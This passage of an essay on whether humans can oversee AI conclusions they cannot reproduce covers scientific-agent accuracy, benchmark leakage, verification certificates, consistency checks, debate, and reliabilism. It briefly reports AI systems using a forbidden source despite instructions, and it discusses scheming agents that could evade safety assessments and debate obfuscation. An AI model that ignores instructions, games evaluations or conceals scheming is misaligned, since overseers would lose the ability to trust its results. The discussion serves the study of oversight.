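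The statements that combined evidence were clearly the least accurate, but there were few of them. The percentages are consistent with 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements being judged accurate, so two more or two fewer accurate statements in the last group would have moved its figure by more than ten points.

The last figure may also be too generous. For interpretations, the experts had instructions to assume that the background facts were correct, so they were judging only the final step. Suppose a conclusion rests on one data statement and one literature statement, and errors in the three are independent. The chance that all of it is sound is then 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. (It could still be true by luck.)

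Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. One of the rejected inferences is an example. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one type of membrane fat in the brains of cooled mice, and 30.0% in similar mice that researchers had kept warm. It interpreted the difference as an adaptation to cold that could help protect the membranes. The expert pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ reliably from either group, so the difference might mean nothing.

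Mitchener and colleagues describe the reasoning in Kosmos reports as fully traceable because every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. A reader can check a statement about data by rerunning the code. A statement that combines sources is harder to trace because no single source contains it, so the reader has to check each source and the inference that connects them. A typical discovery in a report has 25 claims, based on eight or nine searches and analyses. The statements that combine sources are the least accurate and take the most work to trace, but they are also what makes such a system worth using, since a search engine can find papers and an ordinary program can analyse data.

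### An outside test of Kosmos

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. For each hypothesis, they compared the genes Kosmos chose with thousands of random choices from the same data. They judged one hypothesis well supported, one uncertain and one false.

The successful hypothesis concerned a gene called CDO1. Across 16 lines of breast cancer cells, its activity before radiation correlated at 0.70 with how strongly the cells switched on a certain group of genes afterwards, and only 0.39% of random genes matched that. The uncertain hypothesis concerned a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The score ranked patients better than about 98% of random 12-gene scores, but its C-index was only 0.613, where 0.5 is chance, and 37% of the random scores had at least as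 large an estimated effect on risk. The third hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. The correlation was slightly negative, and three-quarters of random gene sets produced one at least as strong.

These verdicts are less firm than they sound. The third test had only four cell lines and was unlikely to detect a real link, so "unsupported" is a fairer description than "false". The success may be overstated, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the data that Kosmos had already analysed, a limitation they acknowledge. If Kosmos chose CDO1 because it stood out in those data, the gene was bound to stand out again. Kosmos had also named a second gene, OGT, as part of the same hypothesis, which did no better than a typical random gene.

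Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos may have found CDO1 because it used published research on metabolism and stress as well as the correlations. If they are right, the best result came from combining sources. One gene is too little evidence to show that, but it is a reason not to treat the 57.9% as proof that combining sources is a mistake, since a risky inference can be worth making if someone tests it afterwards.

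### Summarising medical evidence

Doctors rely on syntheses such as Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a conclusion. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned more than 9,000 of these reviews into a larger test called SciConBench. An AI system has to answer each review's question in a paragraph, and a language model then splits the answer and the experts' conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, and recall is the share of the experts' facts that the system includes. The factual F1 score combines the two.

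Jung and colleagues first tested eight systems on 268 recent reviews: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two systems from Perplexity and the open-source DR Tulu. The best score was 0.508, by o3-deep-research. But the systems could search the web and often found the published review itself, despite instructions not to use it. When the researchers blocked the review and pages that revealed its answer, the best score fell to 0.337.

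For three of the models, the researchers also measured how well they did from memory, without any search.

| Model | From memory | With search | With search, answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

This is close to the removal test described in the previous section, and the result counts against integration. When the filter blocked the answer, none of these models gained noticeably from access to more research, and Gemini did worse. One reason may be that the models had already learned much of the older research in training, so searching mostly repeated it. The filter may also have removed some useful pages along with the answer.

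Like Kosmos, the systems that Jung and colleagues studied were weakest at combining evidence. The researchers examined 20 logs of the systems at work and found failures of synthesis in 18, such as presenting very uncertain evidence as firm or inventing the size of an effect. They found errors in finding or choosing sources in only six.

The scores make the systems look worse than they are, because a fact can lower precision without being wrong. When GPT-5.1 answered from memory, the review supported 37% of its facts, contradicted 4%, and did not mention the other 59%. Its answers contained about 47 facts on average, compared with about eleven in the experts' conclusions. Some of the low score therefore reflects long answers and a different choice of what to mention. But 4% still amounts to about two contradictions per answer. Across the systems and test conditions, between 45% and 84% of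 the answers contradicted the review at least once, which is a serious failing if a doctor acts on one of the contradicted claims.

### When the answer is in the data

A system that finds the answer in its data can seem to have worked it out. In SciConBench the leak was a published document, which a filter can block. A leak is harder to notice when a source was itself made by combining other data. Statistics Netherlands sometimes identifies unmarried couples who live together partly from the fact that they have a child. A household record for 2020 could therefore reflect a birth in early 2021, one of the births the teams were trying to predict.

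Sivak and colleagues removed the people the leak might have affected and scored the models again. The best register model's score fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but another's fell from 0.50 to 0.36. They could not tell whether that model had used the leak or had just lost some easy cases. An overseer who saw only its original score would have had no reason to suspect either.

### Whether newer models will close the gap

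Many of the models in these tests are old by current standards. Whether better models are likely to succeed depends on why these failed. A better model should make fewer mistakes when it combines evidence, and it may detect more often that two sources repeat each other. But it cannot predict chance events, and it can only guess at a decisive fact that nobody recorded. If the answer has leaked into the data, a better model may find it more easily, which would raise its score without showing better judgement.

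For predicting lives, the best evidence in favour of the reply comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany and tested how well it predicted the next event in a person's life. The model predicted the right event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for a decision-tree model, and both the event and the person's age 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. This counts against the general claim that language models cannot beat older methods on such data. The language model in the Dutch challenge was also smaller, with 8 billion parameters to LifeSentence's 24 billion.

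But most of LifeSentence's advantage was in timing, and some of the events are easy to foresee, such as the end of military service, which nearly always follows its start. Liu and colleagues compared it with other models, whereas most of the Dutch survey entries failed to beat a baseline of people's own plans. A stronger model might well raise the Dutch register score of 0.59 by making better use of the order of events, but it could not recover an intention that left no trace in the registers, and the simulated ceiling would still apply.

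The reply is more promising for Kosmos, because training could reduce its tendency to overstate what a result means, and Mitchener and colleagues expect training to help. Their figures date from November 2025. Repeating the same ratings with a current model could easily give higher figures, but measuring the increase would require many more than 19 joined statements.

SciConBench's September 2026 round used 185 recent reviews and blocked access to the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well above the earlier best of 0.337. The other six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The two rounds used different reviews but seem to have been about equally hard, since Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on part of the first set and 0.323 on the second. So one model now scores considerably higher, but several others released long after o3-deep-research still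 score below it.

Princeton's *SciConBench* site adds new reviews every month and tests the latest models from seven laboratories, so it should show whether this progress continues. It is less clear what score would count as closing the gap. The experts' own conclusions score 0.95, but they are compared only with the reviews they came from. Another group of experts, given the same studies, would choose different facts to mention and would disagree about some of them. Nobody has measured how such a group would score, partly because a single Cochrane review can take more than two years.

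## Whether a conclusion can be checked without being reproduced

Premise 3, that people cannot check what they cannot reproduce, is false even for long multiplication. A mathematical result from July 2026 is a more striking counterexample.

### A long search and a short check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

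Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture is false. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts, Alpöge had found a counterexample using the company's AI model Fable 5. It turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

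The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check these three values with school arithmetic. At the second point, for example, F₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes more algebra, but a computer can compute it at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Their entry has the same date as the announcement.

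In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. Such a map consists of three polynomials of degree seven, with only 360 adjustable coefficients between them, but its determinant could contain 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel.

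In a post published a day after the announcement, Tao explains geometrically why the map works. One step still depends on a coincidence that he can verify but cannot explain to his own satisfaction. So people checked a result they had been unable to find, and they did so before they understood it.

Finding the map meant searching an enormous number of possibilities, but verifying it means testing only one. The formulas and the three points are a *certificate*, information that lets someone confirm a claim with much less work than it took to discover. A claim may have a certificate even when its opposite has none. One map is enough to refute the conjecture in three dimensions, but no single example could prove it in two dimensions, where it is still open.

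### Questioning a stronger prover

People can test some claims by asking questions, even when the claims have no short certificate. In an interactive proof, a *prover* with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* asks questions that the prover could not reliably answer if the claim were false.

For example, a friend tells a colour-blind person that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. After enough correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ without seeing the difference.

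Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to a person questioning a language model. In one of their examples, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements to find out whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one. If each check is drawn at random from all 100, the organiser would need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Checking every requirement once would be quicker. If the schedule breaks 20 of them, 14 random checks are enough. Random checking saves work only when an error affects enough of the requirements that a small sample is likely to reveal it.

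Some mathematical results can be checked without being reproduced. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, each with a thousand rows and a thousand columns. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the verifier multiplies the second table by a random list of zeros and ones, then multiplies the first table by the result. The verifier also multiplies the claimed product by the original list and compares the two answers. This takes about three million multiplications. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time, so ten repetitions, each with a new random list, miss the error less than once in a thousand.

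Zhang and colleagues also allow for people making mistakes when they check. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the AI system answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim survives ten rounds 82% of the time and twenty rounds only 67%. To guarantee anything, the overseer needs to know how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly.

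Nobody knows either figure for the patient with the lung shadow. The two tables contain everything that determines their product, but whether the cancer spreads may depend partly on chance or on facts missing from the patient's file. Nor does anyone know of a question that the AI system would probably fail to answer if its prediction were false. Most judgements based on many kinds of data are like this, so overseers have to use weaker checks.

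### Waiting for the outcome

The simplest check is to wait and see what happens. This can reveal errors from any source, including ones nobody thought to look for. But the outcome may come too late to inform the decision, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was correct. If a system estimates a 70% chance that a cancer will spread and the cancer does not spread, the estimate may still have been right.

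Some predictions cannot be checked because people act on them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that nobody can verify a prediction of reoffending if the suspect is in jail. If a court jails everyone whom a program rates as dangerous, the court will learn which of the people it released went on to reoffend, but not which of the people it jailed would have done no harm. The program could be wrong about half the people it rates as dangerous without the error appearing in the court's records. The court could find out by releasing some of these people at random, but few courts would agree to that.

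### Testing a consequence

An overseer who cannot wait for the outcome may be able to test something else that the conclusion implies. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium. If it did, its measured speed should depend on the direction of the Earth's motion. Michelson and Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and did not find it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the episode in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* to show how experiments can correct the judgement of a whole field. They add that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

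Such a test is only as good as the link between the consequence and the conclusion. Suppose 80% of lung tumours that will spread within a year grow visibly in three months, and so do 20% of those that won't. If the doctor thinks the chance of spread is 50%, visible growth raises it to 80% and no growth lowers it to 20%. The result is useful evidence, but it leaves a one-in-five chance of error either way, and waiting for it gives a dangerous tumour three more months to spread.

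The overseer should choose which consequence of the conclusion to test, or at least ask how likely that consequence would be if the conclusion were false, because a system can easily propose a test that even a false conclusion would pass.

### Consistency

An overseer can sometimes prove that a system has made an error without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one figure is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions by the profit someone could make from them. A forecaster who believed both figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out one dollar whatever happens, making a profit of 20 cents.

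Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to chess, forecasting and bail decisions. In a chess position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, on 200,000 such positions. In 0.6% of them, rotating the board changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In another position, the program put its chance of winning at 68%, then at zero after it played its own recommended move. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

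The language models in that study are old, but the problem persists. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself on related questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on real outcomes reduced one measure of contradiction by 15% overall, although the model became worse at negation.

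Passing a test of this kind proves much less than failing it. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about an event and its negation, but its forecasts are uninformative. It would fail a different test, one that compared its forecasts for rain, for a flood given rain, and for both, because it would answer 50% to all three when the first two answers imply 25% for the third.

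A system can pass every possible test of consistency and still be wrong about the world. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is free of contradiction if and only if nobody can construct bets that are certain to profit from it. Probabilities can meet this condition however foolish they are. For example, someone who is certain that the Earth is flat can avoid contradiction by believing that every photograph of a round Earth is fake.

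Consistency and accuracy are still related. When Paleka and colleagues compared language models, those that did better on the conditional-probability test also tended to forecast better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. The negation test predicted forecasting accuracy poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Making a model more consistent also did not reliably make it more accurate.

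Yuan and colleagues found the same with newer models. They tried two methods that each removed every contradiction. Adjusting the figures to the nearest consistent set reduced the forecasting error by 3%, while asking a language model to reconcile them increased it by 4%. When they instead trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before revising the forecast, the error fell by 9%, although some contradictions remained. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but evidence is needed to work out which figure to change.

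A hospital could test the system that read the lung patient's file in similar ways. The predicted risk should not change if someone reorders the clinic notes or converts the blood results to other units. The predicted risk of spread within two years must be at least as high as the risk within one. Entering the same note three times should not raise the risk. If it does, the system is counting copies as new evidence. These tests take little effort, and none requires a doctor who could have made the prediction. But a system that consistently overestimates the danger of small shadows would pass them all.

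### Judging the parts

If a conclusion is too large for any one person to judge, people can divide it into parts and check each one. In a medical case, for example, one specialist can check what the scan shows, another can check the genetic variant, and a third can read the studies that connect the variant to cancer. This should catch misread scans, invented references and faulty calculations.

The individual steps of an argument may still be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if judges assess each step correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they get every step of a ten-step argument right only about 60% of the time.

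Synergy can make the method fail even if every judge is right, because specialists who each look at one marker can miss a risk that depends on both. The parts can also contradict one another even if each is reasonable. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example from the 2026 election for governor of New York, in which separately quoted probabilities for three possible outcomes were 83%, 26% and 24%. Each might pass a check by itself, but they add up to 133%.

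Dependence between results is harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what would happen if AI agents did the research meant to show that a more capable agent is safe. Someone would have to combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Ten papers might all be reassuring but rest on the same assumption.

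An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each paper is certain to be reassuring if the agent is safe, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers then have a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favour of safety, which lowers a 50% chance that the agent is scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared assumption is false, in which case all ten would be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The likelihood ratio falls to about 10, and the chance of scheming is about 9%, even if every paper reported its results correctly. Another hundred papers that rely on the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

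An overseer who reads the papers one at a time will find nothing wrong with them. Catching the error requires asking what the papers have in common. That question may have no clear answer. Bowkis and colleagues note that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. This is meant to spare the judge from having to understand the whole argument, because each side has a reason to point out the other's weakest step. Suppose one system adds up 1,024 numbers and gets the total wrong. Its opponent asks for the subtotal of each half, says which one is wrong, and repeats the challenge on that half. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

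Checking a conclusion through debate fails if the opponent cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater can divide a problem into parts so that exactly one part is wrong, but neither side can feasibly work out which. Both sides know the argument is flawed, but the judge cannot just believe the opponent who says so, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. In the proposed remedy, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be right and does not have to find the faulty one. The theorem behind this assumes idealised debaters, so it is unknown how well the remedy would work for a disputed diagnosis.

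Experiments with human judges have had modest success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, who answered two-choice questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong.

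The debates clearly helped, but only 53 of the 92 judges (58%) were right in the end, when guessing would give 50%. A group of that size guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often. In a larger group, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the judges. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

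In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that devices such as jargon and extra length moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study used only debates in which these devices had already swayed an AI judge.

When weaker AI models were the judges, Carro and colleagues found mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second criticised it and a weaker model judged it. The criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic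 was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that debate can help a judge only when at least one debater has the relevant knowledge. If neither system can tell whether the shadow is dangerous, a debate between them will not reveal whether it is.

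### A second AI system

An overseer can also give the same file to another AI system and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This takes little time or money, and it can catch mistakes that the second system does not also make. It tends to catch fewer when the two systems are similar.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions, and the second will disagree with about 90 of the first's 100 mistakes. But if they share 80 mistakes, the second will disagree with only 20. They will then agree on 960 questions and be wrong on 80 of those, an error rate of 8.3%, compared with 10% for each system alone. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence that an answer is correct.

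Shared errors are likely when systems have the same training data or were built in similar ways. The best models in the Dutch birth challenge came from different teams and still missed many of the same people. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate after reading it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In three-judge panels of copies, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer gave it up 18% of the time.

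A second system from another company, trained on different data, is a better check than a copy of the first. An overseer can measure how many errors the two systems share on questions with known answers, but can only guess whether they share as many on questions that nobody can answer. Planting errors in a file and counting how many the second system finds would help, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

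### Whether verifying is easier than doing

Several of these checks fail on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and whose results people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. The paper's examples of tasks that people systematically misjudge include deciding what a laboratory result means for behaviour outside the laboratory, and combining dependent evidence.

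They argue that AI systems' errors on such tasks will be harder to catch than human ones, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. Some of the remaining mistakes will also be unlike those that human colleagues make. For example, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer used to human researchers might not think to look for that.

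This argument is about future research, and people did catch the current errors that the paper lists. The argument also depends on failure being too dangerous to learn from. Releasing a scheming agent could be catastrophic, so people can't safely release one to see what happens. The argument applies less strongly to a hospital, which can learn from its mistakes over many patients, though those mistakes do terrible harm to some of them.

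The opposite view is that checking work is usually much easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). For example, people can compare smartphones they could never build, and reviewing a research paper takes less effort than writing one. If this holds generally, overseers can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

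John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists often study problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sets of equations, and for those problems checking is easier than solving. Other problems are harder to check than to solve. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

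One response is that an overseer can accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop. This works well when rejecting a sound answer does little harm. It helps the doctor less, because not acting on an unproved warning about a shadow means leaving the shadow untreated.

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) applies the worry to delegation. People who hand over work they could not do themselves often cannot tell good work from bad, so their own expertise limits what they get back. For example, a shopkeeper who commissions a website can see whether the pages load but not whether customers' passwords are safe, and may not know to ask about password security.

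Wentworth's argument fails as a general rule, because most patients could not perform surgery and still choose surgeons with some success. They rely on other surgeons to set examinations and investigate deaths, and on failures that become visible. The shopkeeper can likewise pay a second expert to attack the website. When a conclusion is beyond every human expert, the second expert has to be an AI system, which may share the first system's errors, or else people have to rely on visible failures alone. The argument is therefore strongest for conclusions that no expert can judge and no early outcome will test. It does not apply to the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check even though nobody had managed to find it.

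Experiments could address part of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that only experts can judge, and measuring whether debate or some other aid brings their verdicts closer to the experts'. The result would show how well people can oversee work that is somewhat beyond them, but it might not hold for work that is beyond the experts too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI systems are advancing fastest where premise 3 is weakest. That is somewhat reassuring, because the systems would produce more results like the Jacobian counterexample and fewer brilliant judgements that nobody can check. But progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure, so people might be slow to notice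 if a system became much better than them at one.

Premise 3 can be defended only in a narrower form: people cannot adequately check a conclusion they cannot reproduce if it has no certificate, its outcome will come too late or never, and no experiment can test it in time. Many judgements from heterogeneous data meet all three conditions, but many others do not. Even when a judgement meets them, people can catch some errors.

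| Type of conclusion | Checks available | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical counterexample | Direct calculation, proof-checking software | Nothing about its truth, though people may not yet know why it works |
| Diagnosis with a definitive test, such as scurvy | Blood test or biopsy | Errors in the test itself |
| Hypothesis that joins separate findings, such as fish oil for Raynaud's | Reading the sources, running a trial | Other explanations for the trial's result |
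| Forecast that resolves within months | Waiting, consistency with related forecasts | Whether the probability given for that one event was right |
| Ten-year prognosis | Results for earlier patients, consistency | This patient's outcome, until after the decision |
| Prediction that leads people to prevent the outcome, such as refusing bail | Consistency, random comparison where courts or hospitals allow it | What would have happened to this person otherwise |
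| Overall assessment of many studies | Judging each part, debate, a second AI system | Assumptions that the studies share, and errors that the AI systems share |

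## Whether an opaque but reliable system deserves belief

Premise 4 of the argument is that people can oversee a conclusion only if they can check it. A doctor who receives a ten-year prognosis cannot adequately check it before the decision is due, so by this premise nobody can oversee it. But people accept many conclusions they cannot check, because they have good reason to trust the source. Ross (2022) observes in *AI and the expert* that an expert's reasoning is a black box to most people, who still act reasonably when they evacuate because meteorologists have forecast a hurricane.

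The comparison with meteorologists is incomplete, because they can examine one another's reasoning. When a system reaches a conclusion beyond every expert, no expert can examine its reasoning in this way, and people have only evidence that the system is usually right. Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence is enough to justify believing the conclusion.

### Opacity that learning cannot remove

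*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from two definitions by Humphreys. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which Durán and Formanek take to be the steps that justify its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. For example, payroll software may be opaque to a surgeon, but not essentially opaque, because the surgeon could learn to program.

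Durán and Formanek take "impossible" here to mean impossible for a human with limited time, space and mental capacity. It cannot mean logically impossible, since the idea of a person following a trillion steps contains no contradiction. The computer may discard its intermediate steps before anyone sees them, or keep them all and leave too many to check. Checking a trillion steps at one a second would take more than 31,000 years.

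The philosopher Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, because well-designed programs consist of modules that people can inspect. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, by deliberately hiding the details of one module from people who work on another. Newman's objection is even weaker for neural networks, because nobody designs their internal features. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti gives the example of brain scans. A psychiatrist might choose to measure the thickness of the cortex, which other psychiatrists would understand, but a network that constructs its own features may produce numbers that correspond to nothing in psychiatry. Ratti nevertheless thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about machine learning, because scientists keep control of other important parts of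 the work.

Essential opacity matters when the process is the only evidence for its result. It does not by itself make a result doubtful. Nobody could follow every step of the computation that led to the Jacobian counterexample, but anyone can check the polynomial map itself.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results without following every step that led to them. If following every step were required, nobody could justifiably believe most simulations. Their account adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which is likely to make another good cup tomorrow, unlike a bad machine that made one by luck. In Durán and Formanek's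 version, *computational reliabilism*, the process is a computer simulation, and researchers are justified in believing its results if it produces trustworthy ones most of the time.

Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. That would be of little use to an overseer, because a doctor with a reliable system might have exactly the same information as a doctor with an unreliable one. Durán and Formanek therefore expect researchers who call a method reliable to give reasons, which can come from four sources. The first is verification and validation. Verification confirms that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results shared by differently built models, such as two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented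 individual people. The third is the method's history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak evidence on its own. Each source must also be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, including accuracy; the use of sound scientific concepts and theories; and the debates, tests and replications through which communities accept or reject a system. A track record is therefore only part of the evidence. Durán defines reliability as a propensity to produce true results, and a system might have a good record without that propensity.

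In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else. Given one photo from each group, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán argues that however accurate the network is, it gives no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not on facial features.

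That goes too far, because if the network had kept its accuracy on thousands of new faces from other countries and other cameras, its output would be evidence of something, though not a decent basis for treating anybody as a criminal. Background knowledge gives us a strong reason to expect the accuracy to collapse on new faces. Durán also mentions Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicted well although it was wrong about how planets move. An astronomer who used it was justified in believing its predictions of where Mars would appear, but not its explanation.

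A reliable system can also be right by luck. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) compares some conclusions from reliable models with Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge. A standard example is a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Ratti describes a similar danger, in which a network classifies scans as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image. If that information is a mark left by one hospital's scanner, the network will stop being reliable when the hospital replaces the scanner.

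A system that is reliable overall may still produce some kinds of output that do not deserve belief. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a system detects 9 of them but also raises 50 false alarms. It is right about 949 patients, or 95%, but only 9 of its 59 alarms are correct, so a patient who receives one has about a 15% chance of having cancer. An overseer therefore needs to know how reliable the system is when it gives a particular kind of answer about a particular kind of patient. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case.

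Suppose that 90 of every 100 alarms are correct. A doctor is justified in being 90% confident of each one without checking any of them. But the doctor does not know which ten are wrong, and detecting wrong conclusions is part of oversight. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), this kind of evaluation applies to a model's overall record, not to individual decisions. A hospital can therefore use it to oversee the *system*, by measuring how often it is wrong and withdrawing it if errors become too common. Premise 4 still holds for individual conclusions, but the argument gives no reason to think that people cannot oversee the system that produces them.

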